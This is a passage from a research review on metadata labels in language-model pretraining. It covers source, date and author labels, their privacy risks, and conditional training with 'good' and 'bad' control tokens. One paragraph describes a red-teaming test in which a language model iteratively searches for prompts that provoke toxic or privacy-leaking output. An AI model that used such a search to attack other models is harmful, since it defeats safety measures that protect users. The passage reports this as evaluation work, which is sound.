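LocalNewsQA covers facts, but the team also tested the models on opinions and norms. At 3 billion parameters, labels raised accuracy by 8.4 points on GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on international opinion surveys, and by 5.1 points on NormAd, which tests judgements about whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country. Labels produced no significant gain on WorldValuesBench.

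According to the appendix, these results come from a different comparison than the switching test, so they may be weaker evidence for labelled training than they appear. One model had labels in both its training and its prompt, and the other had them in neither. The 8.4-point gain therefore combines the effect of labelled training with the effect of telling the model which country the question is about. If the pattern for opinions were the same as for the factual questions, most of the gain would come from the prompt.

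Some indirect evidence suggests that labels in the prompt don't explain the 8.4-point gain on their own. When the team added labels to the prompts of 20 versions of public models, accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA changed by between −2.1 and +0.4 points, which makes it more likely that labelled training mattered for the gain. The evidence is weaker on NormAd, where Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.6 points from the prompt alone and some other models scored lower. Testing the 3-billion-parameter control model with labels in its prompts on both benchmarks would settle the question without new pretraining.

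WorldValuesBench compares the model's distribution of answers with the distribution in a survey, while the other two tests count correct answers. It uses earth mover's distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Labels improved the score by a small but statistically significant 0.03 at 1 billion parameters, and by 0.00 at 3 billion. A model could get better at naming a country's most common opinion without getting better at estimating how many people hold it.

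Mukherjee and colleagues also placed the models on a map that arranges countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. They asked each model to answer as each of 15 countries and measured the distance between the model's position and the country's real one. Labels in both training and prompt reduced the average distance from 5.79 to 2.61 at 3 billion parameters, and from 6.91 to 1.42 at 1 billion. But the requested country was among the three closest matches in only 3 of the 15 cases, and labels didn't improve this. Guessing would do as well if the candidates were the same 15 countries. The labelled models seem to have moved into the part of the map where human populations are, with little sign that they matched the right population. The team likewise interprets the result as movement in the right direction that doesn't recover individual countries.

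A country label also helps more with facts than with opinions, which vary within a country. Every newspaper in Sri Lanka would give the same name for the department that runs the census, so once a model knows the country, only one answer is right. But if the Gazette wants dogs on leads and a rival paper in the same town wants them to run free, their articles have the same country and continent labels, and only the address distinguishes them. A model that answers for the United Kingdom still mixes the two papers' views in proportion to how much each publishes.

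LocalNewsQA can't test that separation because it has no questions on which two outlets in one country disagree, and the addresses in its prompts are invented, such as www.globalfactcheck.org with a country code added. The models trained on real addresses, so a test with two real newspapers from the same country should be possible. The team warns against treating a geographic label as a proxy for a person's values.

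### Real and invented addresses

Gao and colleagues tested the web addresses of real publishers. After the cooldown, they gave their labelled model multiple-choice questions with no worked examples, using three different prompts. One prompt had no address, one began with boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts, and one began with www.factmonster.com, a trivia site. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each prompt.

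| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The model scored higher with the trivia site's address than with the forum's on all four tests, by 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA and by 4.0 to 4.6 points on the others. The team sampled 1,000 questions for each test, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance, but 7.3 points is too large for that. The model had evidently kept some association between addresses and kinds of text through the cooldown.

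This comparison has no control model. For a comparison with one, the team tested both the labelled model and a standard model with invented addresses, one for each of ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for a test about social situations. They chose each address without trying alternatives. On average, the addresses raised the labelled model's score from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8. Labelled training therefore seems to make a model more responsive to addresses, although a half-point gain from a single training run is modest evidence.

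The address of English Wikipedia had a clearer effect on offensive language. Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short passages from an empty prompt, or from a prompt containing only en.wikipedia.org, and scored them with an automatic classifier of toxic comments. The address lowered the average toxicity of both models, and more so for the labelled one. They report that the labelled model's passages with the address were several times less likely to be toxic than the standard model's passages without it. Some of this reduction probably comes from a change of subject. A model prompted with an encyclopedia's address will write about subjects such as rivers and football seasons, which give fewer occasions for insults than a forum argument does. The result shows that an address can select a genre, which is easier than selecting one publication's view of a question that others also discuss.

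A model can't have learned from the documents of a site that doesn't exist, so its response to an invented address has to come from the words in the name and their resemblance to names it has seen. The same could happen with the Gazette's address. The model may draw on Gazette editorials from its training, or it may only associate "gazette" with local newspapers and write what they usually say. Either could produce a confident column in favour of leads.

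For a large publisher, the model may well rely mostly on what it learned from that publisher's documents. For the many sites that supply only a handful of documents, it seems more likely to guess from the name, and a reader couldn't tell the difference from the output. A tester could check by also using the address of an invented newspaper with a similar name. If the model gives the same opinions under both addresses, it isn't drawing on anything specific to the Gazette. Using random strings as labels would also help, since a model can learn them but can't guess anything from an unfamiliar one.

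### The year as a label

Dates can be used as labels in the same way as places, because many statements are true only for a time. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on some text saying that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and other text saying that he plays for the Lakers. Without dates to show when each was true, the model divides its confidence between the two teams. The mixture formula applies here too, with years in place of publishers.

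To fix this, they put a short prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text. They continued training T5, an existing model from Google, on sentences from news articles published between 2010 and 2018. In each sentence they hid a name or date for the model to fill in. One version trained with the year prefix and another on the same sentences without it. A third approach used nine separate models, one for each year.

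For the test, the team built TempLAMA from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended. They chose nine relations, including a person's employer, political party and sports team, and kept cases where the answer changed over time. For each year in which an answer held, they wrote a sentence with a gap, which gave 50,310 queries. "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" should produce Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The people and organisations in the test queries didn't appear in the few TempLAMA examples used for training, so the model had to learn the answers from other text.

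The score, called F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For 2010–2018, the model without dates scored 28.1, the nine yearly models together scored 28.5, and the model with the year prefix scored 29.6. For 2019–2020, which none of the news text covered, the scores were 19.8, 21.8 and 22.2, in the same order. Over the whole period, the prefix made no useful difference to the smallest model (110 million parameters) but raised the largest model's score (11 billion parameters) from 28.4 to 30.5.

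The date prefix can correct a model's answers about who held office in a given year. When asked who headed New York City's government in 2016, the undated model answered Michael Bloomberg, while the dated model correctly answered Bill de Blasio. When asked what position Theresa May held in 2014, the undated model answered prime minister, which she became later, and the dated model correctly answered home secretary.

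An average gain of 1.5 points is surprisingly small given such examples. According to the team's description, the undated model did not receive the year as input, so the prefix should have had an easy advantage on questions whose answers change over time. For the same reason, this comparison, like the one on opinions in *MAPLE*, doesn't separate the effect of training with a label from the effect of having the label at test time.

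The prefix helped more when the team continued training both models on a mixture of articles from 2019 and earlier years. The undated model learned the new facts but got worse at the old ones. The dated model learned them too and got only slightly worse on 2010–2018, as long as no more than about 60% of the mixture was from 2019. After 10,000 further steps on equal shares of old and new text, it performed as well as a dated model retrained for 300,000 steps. A year label can evidently help a model add a later answer without overwriting the earlier one.

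Dhingra's team shuffled together text from different years, which makes the year label more useful. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) points out that the label helps prediction much less when a model reads its training text in chronological order, because the year then hardly varies at any given stage.

Large developers don't necessarily include dates at all. *Step 3.5 Flash*, for instance, lists no date among its examples of metadata.

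### Keeping later text out

A year prefix leaves text from every period in the same parameters, so a model told that it is 2014 may still draw on something written in 2020. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, prevent this by training separate models on separate periods. They divided web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trained a model with 480 million parameters on each. For a question about year *t*, they switch off every model whose slice comes later and combine the predictions of the rest:

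p(next word | context) = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ(next word | context),

where *k* runs over the slices up to year *t* and the weights wₖ add up to one. In the simplest version all the weights are equal. In two others a small network sets them according to the text.

The team tested this on 10,063 questions whose wrong answers were mostly right at some other time. The best versions scored about three percentage points higher than public 3-billion-parameter models that were given the date in their prompts, and cut timing errors by up to 15%. The combined models had lower general ability, averaging 0.496 on eight standard tests, compared with 0.525 for a single model trained on all the text.

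The method guarantees that later knowledge stays out of an old perspective, but it is poorly suited to keeping old views out of a current one. The corpus dates each page by when a crawler collected it, and a page collected in 2023 may have been written in 2009. Nothing written after 2014 can therefore reach the 2013–2014 model, but old text can reach all of the models. A question about the present also uses every slice, including the earliest.

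### Superseded moral views

Old views in current answers are the bigger concern for anyone who wants a model to learn present-day values. For example, text from 1910 and text from 2020 would mostly disagree on whether a married woman should give up her job, and a model trained on both without dates has to mix their answers. A date label could in principle let the model learn both views and keep them apart.

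No published experiment appears to have measured whether date labels change a model's moral judgements. TempLAMA tests facts such as people's employers and football clubs, and *TiMoE* also tests facts. Measuring the effect on moral judgements would require training one model on dated text from several periods, then testing its judgements under different dates. Existing research covers parts of this experiment.

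The views expressed in text change over time, and a date label could capture that change. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) traced moral attitudes toward slavery and democracy through text from 1800 to 2000. It also compared its method's predictions with a 2013 survey in which people from 40 countries judged the morality of topics such as abortion.

Models trained on text from a single period absorb its morality. *ProgressGym* (2024) built a separate model for each century from the 13th to the 21st and scored them on 19 moral dimensions. It found mostly gradual change, with some abrupt shifts and returns to earlier values. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models only on Polish text from before 1918. A small one, prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, produced the stock antisemitic figure of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.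 This is a single sample, and the prompt named the topic, but it illustrates what a model can learn from old text.

In both cases, the separation comes from leaving out text from other periods. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the developers even delete library stamps and catalogue numbers from scanned books, because modern librarians added them. Information about where a text came from is contamination for a model of this kind. These models can show what a period's writing contains, but not whether a label could help one model keep several periods apart. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) studies the effect on users, and reports that people who interacted with a model limited to old text became less inclined to think the past more moral than the present.

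A date in the prompt is the other partial substitute. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 866 questions set between 1831 and 1930, each with a frame that gives a date and usually a nationality or the author's standpoint. None of the models tested represented the past in a fully persuasive way. One part of the benchmark measures which of several answers a model assigns the highest probability when asked to write a passage for a particular setting. Qwen 2.5, a modern model with 72 billion parameters, ranked the authentic answer first only 8.8% of the time. With three to seven wrong answers per question, random guessing would do better, so the model probably favored answers in modern wording. A model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text up to 1930 scored 24.9%, and a model of the same size trained on web text scored 13.6%. Stating the date wasn't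 enough for the modern models, and it remains untested whether date labels in training would have helped them.

Without a label, a model may still default to the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It prompts models with words such as "In 1990 there" or "In 2030 there" and checks whether they predict a past, present or future verb. Across 13 models, the year at which the tense changed was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. This doesn't show that the models' moral views are equally up to date. The prompts contain a year, and training text constantly pairs years with tenses, whereas an old argument about married women may contain no year at all.

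The choice of date matters too. Dhingra's team notes that an article's publication date may not match the dates of the events it describes, and only 3.9% of the sentences in their news data mention a year from 2010 to 2018. The problem is worse for moral texts because people keep reprinting them. If a website posted a Victorian sermon in 2023, a date label taken from the crawl or the web page would teach the model that the sermon's views belong to 2023. A useful label would need the year the text was written, which is much harder to obtain.

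Even an accurate date leaves much disagreement unresolved. Underwood's team remarks that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do in 2026. One of their questions is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The authentic answer, from an Indian nationalist's history of 1922, stresses that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A competing answer, from an 1882 report for the colonial government, credits him with the decisive push. The two texts differ in date, but their authors' standpoints explain the disagreement better. A date label can also identify what people wrote in 2020, but whether that is better than what they wrote in 1910 is a separate moral judgement.

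A direct test could follow the design of the switching experiment. Researchers would train two models on the same text from several decades, one with the year of composition and one without. They would then ask both models moral questions, naming one of those years in each prompt, and compare the answers with opinion polls from that year. They would also need to ask the questions without a year, to see whether the ordinary answers of the model trained with years were any closer to current opinion. Finding data may be the hardest part, because copyright makes text from before 1931 the easiest to obtain, as Underwood and colleagues explain, but regular national polling began only in the mid-1930s.

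## Labels for the author

A publisher label treats a whole newspaper as one source, even though its writers disagree. Suppose the Gazette's editor wants dogs kept on leads while its nature columnist, Ann Reed, wants them to run free. A model given only the Gazette's address as a label learns a mixture of the two views, which an author label could separate. An author label would also keep Reed's views together if she moved to a rival paper and later wrote a book, whereas publisher labels would divide them among three sources.

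### A hundred letters from one resident

Researchers who train models on authorship usually justify it by citing the ecological fallacy. *Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for treating several texts by the same person as if they were independent. *Large Human Language Models* (Soni, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Robinson's 1950 work. Social scientists more often use the term for a related mistake, inferring something about individuals from averages over their group.

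Some survey arithmetic shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose the Gazette prints 100 letters about dogs, all from one resident, and that two letters by the same person typically have a correlation of 0.5 in how strongly they favour leads. The number of independent letters that would tell us as much about the town's average opinion is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

A standard language model reads the 100 letters as separate documents and isn't told that they share an author. Soni and colleagues compare this to assuming that "a single universal author" wrote everything. Telling the model who wrote each letter would let it use one letter to predict the next. But the resident would still count more than once, because the training loss adds up over every word of all 100 letters.

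### An identifier, a group or earlier writing

The simplest way to label a text with its author is to put a name or an arbitrary identifier in front of it. *UserIdentifier* (Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2021) did this for sentiment analysis, using one shared model for all users and a fixed string for each. Randomly generated strings beat the best earlier method, which used learned prefixes, by up to 13%. The string doesn't need to mean anything, as with Gao and colleagues' random labels for websites.

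A developer can also use traits that the author shares with other people, such as age, gender or education. This needs less text from each person and might help with authors the model has never seen. The third option is to supply the author's earlier writing, so that the model estimates

p(next word | this text so far, the author's earlier texts).

The model's prediction depends on an author's earlier writing in the same way as on a source label, though the writing isn't strictly a label because it doesn't explicitly identify the author.

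In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared identifiers with group traits as labels for people who rate texts, rather than for authors. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. In one version, the input began with a label such as "Annotator: unique identifier 72". In another, it gave the rater's race, age, gender and education instead. They repeated each main experiment with 30 random seeds.

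For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, traits improved the predictions somewhat and identifiers improved them much more. Adding traits to an identifier made no substantial difference. For new raters, both kinds of label improved predictions negligibly, if at all, over the text alone. Identifiers can't help with people the model has never seen, but traits should have helped if the model had learned how people of a given age or education tend to rate things.

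The team found the explanation by comparing raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters who had a common one. Traits helped mainly with the unique raters. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in their forties. With common combinations, the gains were small and inconsistent. However, Orlikowski's team cites a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding traits helped and adding identifiers gave worse results than using the text alone. All the raters in the five datasets were from the United States.

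Identifiers also helped the model predict the distribution of ratings when people disagreed about a text. This is the most encouraging result for keeping viewpoints apart, although a rating is much easier to reproduce than an argument.

### How a running author state works

Soni's team introduced human language modelling in 2022 as a way to use earlier writing without giving each person an identifier. Their model, HaRT, adds a running author state to GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers. The state is a list of numbers that summarises what the author has written so far. The procedure is as follows:

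1. Put the author's posts in order of date and divide them into blocks of 1,024 tokens, up to a maximum of eight blocks in training.
2. Start with a state computed from the posts of more than 500 people, so that every author begins as an average one.
3. Run the model over the first block. In the second layer, combine the state with the representation of each token to form its query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on.
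4. Take the output of the eleventh layer and update the state.
5. Carry the new state to the next block and repeat.

The update in the fourth step is

Uᵢ = tanh(W_U Uᵢ₋₁ + W_H Hᵢ),

where Uᵢ is the state after block *i*, Hᵢ is the output of the eleventh layer, and W_U and W_H are matrices that the model learns. The function tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1. If Reed's earlier columns praise dogs that roam, the state can make "free" a more probable word after "Dogs should run". But it has to summarise her vocabulary, subjects and moods as well, and nothing in the training tells the model which parts are opinions.

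The team trained HaRT on posts from about 96,000 users of Facebook and Twitter and tested it on 2,000 others. HaRT had a perplexity of 26.1 on the new users' posts, compared with 48.5 for a GPT-2 model trained on the same posts without author information. This is a very large reduction, about 0.9 bits per token. However, the comparison favors HaRT, because the GPT-2 model read one post at a time, while HaRT could also use earlier posts in the same block. Some of the reduction may come from simple repetition, such as a hashtag that appears in several posts. Still, longer histories helped, with a large improvement from two blocks to four and a smaller one from four to eight.

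HaRT also did better at stance detection, in which a model reads a tweet and decides whether its author is for, against or neutral on a topic such as atheism or abortion. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.1, compared with 68.6 for the GPT-2 model. HaRT still scored 70.8 when the team left out each author's earlier tweets, so nearly all of the gain came from what it had learned in pretraining rather than from those tweets.

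### Individual authors compared with groups

In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) tested whether group traits, individual histories or both work best. They used HaRT for individual histories and a version of the older model BERT for groups. For the combination, they trained HaRT to predict both the text and, from its running state, the author's age. The models therefore learned to infer age instead of receiving it as a label.

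The table gives correlations for the first two tasks and F1 scores for the other three. Openness is a personality trait, and the topic scores are for reviews by people under 35.

| Author information in pretraining | Age | Openness | Stance | Topic | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | 0.839 | 0.521 | 68.60 | 69.77 | 63.93 |
| Group (BERT) | – | – | – | 69.30 | 64.10 |
| Individual (HaRT) | 0.868 | 0.619 | 71.10 | 69.84 | 64.33 |
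| Both (HaRT with age) | 0.890 | 0.658 | 70.82 | 69.21 | 62.56 |

Combining individual histories with group traits worked best for estimating age and openness from many posts by one person. Individual histories alone worked best on the three single-document tasks. The team takes this as a reason to leave out group traits for personal matters such as stance.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. HaRT's lead over GPT-2 on the single-document tasks was not statistically significant in this study, although the 2022 paper had used a different test and found a significant difference between the same two stance scores. The reviews used for topic and age group came without author identifiers or earlier writing, so HaRT had no information about individual authors for those tasks. The study also didn't test the group model on stance, the only task about opinions.

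### Author context in a larger model

A model with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, might already infer enough about an author from a single text. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*. They collected 889 million tokens by 117,656 authors from product reviews, blogs, books, Twitter, Reddit and the question-and-answer network StackExchange. They then continued pretraining the model on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, each containing one author's texts, in date order where dates were available. This design drops the running state because a model that reads such long sequences can look back at the earlier texts directly.

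The team used QLoRA to save computing power. It stores the original model in compressed form and trains only a small set of added parameters, here about 0.17% of the total. They also trained a control model on the same collection, with each document presented separately. The control is useful but imperfect because its training used at most 200 tokens of each document, so it covered much less of the books.

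The team then fine-tuned all three models on eight tasks, with and without the author's earlier writing. The table shows F1 scores for three of the tasks. The first score in each pair is without the earlier writing.

| Model before fine-tuning | Stars in business reviews | Stance | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70.93 → 74.36 | 71.37 → 69.09 | 52.45 → 52.28 |
| Trained on separate documents | 70.93 → 73.56 | 73.65 → 72.41 | 51.69 → 54.17 |
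| Trained on documents grouped by author | 70.82 → 73.36 | 72.32 → 70.77 | 52.02 → 57.50 |

Earlier writing clearly helped with star ratings. Two reviewers with the same opinion may give different ratings, and past reviews reveal something about a person's standards. This gain didn't depend on pretraining by author, because the original Llama improved just as much. Pretraining by author seemed to help most with occupation. When both models were given earlier writing, the model pretrained by author led the original Llama by 5.2 points, but the lead shrank to 1.1 and 0.5 points in two repeats with other random seeds.

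Grouping by author helped more clearly when the team kept the models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their outputs. Including an author's earlier writing lowered the original Llama's score on business reviews from 65.99 to 63.37, but raised the author-trained model's score from 66.15 to 66.80. Pretraining had apparently taught the author-trained model to use an author's other texts.

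Stance is the task most closely related to viewpoints, and in the fine-tuning experiments, adding an author's earlier writing lowered all three models' stance scores. The best stance score came from the control model, which had trained on separate documents and saw only the tweet. The test was weak because the median author in the stance data had one tweet and 19 words in all, so the models had no history to use for many authors. In a separate experiment, putting the earlier tweets into the prompt of an instruction-tuned Llama raised the stance score from 68.44 to 70.35. The evidence that author context helps identify opinions is mixed at best.

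### Whether the model gets the author's opinion right

These experiments measure how well a model predicts words or sorts texts and people into categories. None of them measures whether a model asked for Reed's view gives the view she holds. Even in stance detection, the model reads a tweet that already expresses an opinion and only has to classify it. A test of selection would again include a second author who disagrees with Reed. It would withhold everything Reed wrote on one question, ask the model for her answer, and compare its response with what she wrote.

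Classification errors in the 2026 study suggest how such a test could go wrong. One customer praised a Chinese restaurant and gave it four stars. The model predicted the rating correctly without the customer's earlier reviews, but predicted one star when given them, because most were long complaints. It gave too much weight to the customer's usual opinions, even though the new review expressed the opposite. The same error could occur with an author who changes her mind.

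In the nearest thing to a direct test, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and asked 425 people to pick out his real answer from the five. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy were close to the 20% expected from guessing.

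The experts were wrong about half the time, which is impressive, but they were judging which answer sounded most like Dennett, and a model can write convincingly in his style while defending a position he rejects. The experiment also used a separate model for Dennett alone, with no labels to distinguish his views from other people's. *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022), a blog post about the project, reports that the training text ran to millions of words, which makes him an unusually favourable case.

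Research on "digital twins" tests more directly whether a model can answer for a particular person, though the model gets the personal information in its prompt rather than in training. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models read a person's writing and filled in a personality questionnaire on that person's behalf. Their answers often stayed close to the population average, with GPT-4 as a partial exception. Because most people are near the average, such answers can have a low average error even if they contain no information about the individual. A fidelity test for authors would have the same problem if most of its questions were about things on which people agree.

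More detailed information seems to help with style. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that twins given detailed personal data wrote more like humans than twins given only demographic traits, but for most of the models the difference from human writing remained statistically significant.

### Missing authors and borrowed names

Author labels are much harder to obtain than publisher labels. Some web pages don't name their author, and those that do put the name somewhere in the text, in a format that varies by site. A page may also have no author, like a shop's product page, or hundreds, like an encyclopedia article. Soni and colleagues note that reviews, Reddit posts, blogs, books and news articles come with author identifiers. This range of sources is useful, but the 2026 experiment had only 889 million tokens, about one twenty-thousandth of what StepFun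 used to pretrain Step 3.5 Flash.

Most people also write too little for a model to learn their views. HaRT's training data included only users with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. That threshold is low, but it still excludes a resident who writes to the Gazette once in her life, and it favors people who like to post. A model trained on those people might represent each of them accurately and still misrepresent the town as a whole.

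The name on a text may also be the wrong one. A pseudonym causes little trouble if its owner always uses it, since the label still connects the texts. If the owner has three accounts, the model treats them as three people with similar views. Ghostwriting can make separate people seem more alike. When a press officer writes columns for the mayor and for the head of the bus company, the texts under both names share a prose style, and the opinions may belong to the mayor, the company or neither.

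### When a report quotes two opponents

Even a correct author label covers only the person who wrote the document, and documents are full of other people's words. Suppose that Reed also reports news for the Gazette:

```
URL: gazette.example
AUTHOR: Ann Reed

The council votes on Tuesday on a new rule for the city park.
"Dogs belong on leads," said Tom Price, whose son fell when a
spaniel ran into him. Maya Lund, who runs the dog club,
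disagreed. "Dogs need to run," she said.
```

Both quotations follow Reed's label, so training raises the probability of both sentences given her name. Suppose she has written 20 reports like this one and one column arguing that dogs should run free. Her label then precedes 20 statements in favour of leads and 21 against. A model that relied on the label alone would give her own view a probability of 21/41, or 51%, although it is the only view she has expressed as her own.

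A capable model should do better, because the report identifies its speakers. The model can use quotation marks and the words "said Tom Price" to learn what Reed tends to quote separately from what she writes in her own voice. None of the studies above measured how reliably a model does this. Paraphrasing makes it harder, because "Residents are tired of loose dogs" might be Price's complaint, a summary of many interviews or Reed's own impression. Methods that use an author's earlier writing have the same difficulty, since Reed's earlier reports include Price's and Lund's words.

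A developer could label each quotation with its speaker. Software would have to identify the speakers, including the "she" in the last sentence, and any mistake would attribute an opinion to someone who may reject it. Price's label would rest on one remark that Reed selected from a longer conversation. The language model would also have a label under Price's name, which he did not agree to by talking to a reporter.

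### Answering as a private person

The better author labels work, the more they threaten privacy. If a model could reliably give Price's views, an employer could ask it what he thinks about trade unions, or a campaigner could test messages on the simulated Price before approaching him. A correct answer might reveal something he chose not to say in public, and a wrong one could do as much damage, because people may treat it as his opinion and he has no easy way to disprove it. Dennett cooperated with the project that imitated him, but Price may not know that a label for him exists.

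The research teams acknowledge these dangers, and their stated precautions mostly concern the training data. In 2022, Soni and colleagues released only a version of HaRT that had not trained on private Facebook posts, even though the users had consented to the research. The 2026 team removed user identifiers from its corpus and checked the result by hand. These precautions give some protection to people in the corpus but little to anyone whose posts are easy to find. The models in the 2026 study take an author's texts as input, so a user can supply Price's posts at any time. The fine-tuned models' age estimates for bloggers outside their training data had a correlation of 0.916 with the bloggers' actual ages.

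Group labels such as "a man in his forties" lose the differences between individuals that author labels are meant to capture. In Orlikowski's experiment, common combinations of traits brought little benefit, and the rare combinations that did help were the ones that pointed to a single person. Group labels seem safer because each one fits many people, but a developer who adds traits until the labels become useful may end up identifying individuals.

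Hashing replaces a name with a string of characters computed from it. Mireshghallah's results suggest that a model could learn from such strings about as well as from names. But a user who wants Reed's view has to know her string, and a reader can't identify an author from a tracing answer that gives only a string. Hashing also gives limited protection, because anyone who knows the method can apply it to the name "Tom Price" and get his label. Random strings prevent that, but somebody who has one of Price's posts could still try every label and see which one makes the post most probable.

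Soni and colleagues name differential privacy as a condition for releasing the full version of HaRT. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one record or, in a stricter form, on any one person's data. The stricter form conflicts with a label for Price, since a model that would be almost the same without his texts can't have learned much about his views. It fits better with methods that use a person's earlier writing, where training teaches a general skill and the model receives personal information only later. Soni and colleagues add that people could run smaller models on their own machines, so that sensitive text never leaves those machines. This protects users who want a model tailored to them, but not someone whose posts a stranger has copied.

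A developer could also restrict named labels to people who publish opinions under their own names as part of their work, such as columnists and politicians. That would allow labels for Reed and the mayor but not for Price or Lund. This is probably the least harmful option here, and these are also the authors with enough text for a model to learn from. But the model would then learn the views of people who write for a living much better than those of everyone else who uses the park.

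## Labels that score or describe the text

Author labels require a name, which many web pages don't give. Scores are easier to obtain because a program can compute them from the text alone, even for every sentence in a corpus. But a score records the scorer's assessment of a text, and two authors with opposite opinions can easily get the same score.

### A mark before every sentence

The method comes from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They wanted models to learn from the unpleasant parts of the web without imitating them. Deleting those parts is the obvious alternative, but they argue that it badly handicaps a model and can amplify social biases. Their method, conditional training, has five steps:

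1. Divide each document into sentences, or into lines if it is computer code.
2. Run a scoring function R on each piece. A higher value of R means that the piece is more desirable.
3. Put a "good" control token before the piece if R is at or above a threshold t, and a "bad" token otherwise.
4. Train the model on the text and the control tokens together.
5. When generating text, start with the "good" token.

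The training loss includes the control tokens, so the model also learns to predict whether the next sentence will score well. Korbak and colleagues found that marking each sentence worked much better than using one code for a whole sequence, as Keskar and colleagues had done. They left about 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

They tested the method on three tasks, each with its own scorer. To reduce offensive language, they used Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, and set R to minus that probability. To reduce leaks of personal information, they used a program that detects items such as email addresses, phone numbers and names, and set R to minus the number of items per character. To make Python code follow PEP8, the language's style guide, they set R to minus the number of violations per character.

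The threshold determines how much of the corpus counts as good. For personal information and code, the team chose zero, so a single detected item makes a sentence "bad". For toxicity they report a threshold of 0.00056, which must be an upper limit on the probability of toxicity, since R is never positive. This limit is so strict that even a sentence the classifier scores as 99.9% likely to be harmless is labeled "bad".

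The team compared several thresholds for each task, judging each by how much unwanted text the model produced and how far its predictions departed from those of GPT-3, a much larger model used as a standard of ability. The label "good" therefore has no fixed meaning outside this procedure. A higher threshold would have changed some sentences from "good" to "bad".

### Less unwanted text at little cost

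Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with standard pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of text. The table's last column gives the average score of the models from the toxicity experiment on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task.

| Method | What it does with low-scoring text | GLUE |
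|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | Trains on it as usual | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Trains on it after a "bad" token | 71.4 |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | Trains the model to make its words less probable | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below what the model expected | 66.0 |
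| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight the lower it scores | 58.2 |

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with very little loss of ability. In each of the three tasks, no other method both produced less unwanted text and stayed closer to GPT-3. Conditional training was the only method for which this held, which made it the best compromise overall. Filtering produced tidier code but stayed less close to GPT-3. Conditional training did less well on a test of programming ability, where filtering and both kinds of regression matched or beat it. It also made the generated text somewhat less varied.

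The team scored the output with the same programs that had labeled the training text. This is a fair way to test whether the control token works, but it can't reveal those programs' mistakes. If Detoxify misses a certain kind of polite contempt, the model can learn to associate it with the "good" label, and the measured toxicity will still fall.

In a further test, another language model searched for prompts that would provoke unwanted text, using successful prompts as examples for new ones over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score stayed up to ten times lower than the standard model's. But the conditional model's score kept rising without levelling off, so a more persistent attacker would probably have provoked more unwanted text.

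### Marks from the start or marks at the end

Developers usually introduce human preferences after pretraining. To test whether starting earlier helps, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that were 50% or 90% through training and used the marks only for the rest. On personal information, the model trained with marks throughout had an average score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for marks in the last half and 0.0023 for marks in the last tenth. It took ten rounds of attack for the fully marked model to reach the score that a late-marked model had after one.

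This is good evidence that more labelled training helps, but weaker evidence that early labels are better than late ones. The model with marks throughout was trained on twice as many marked sentences as the model given marks from the halfway point, and ten times as many as the one given them only for the last tenth. When marks were introduced late, the new tokens also disrupted the models for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter stage. A developer adding source labels to a finished model would probably face a similar disadvantage, although Korbak and colleagues did not test source labels.

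### The scorer's opinion and the author's

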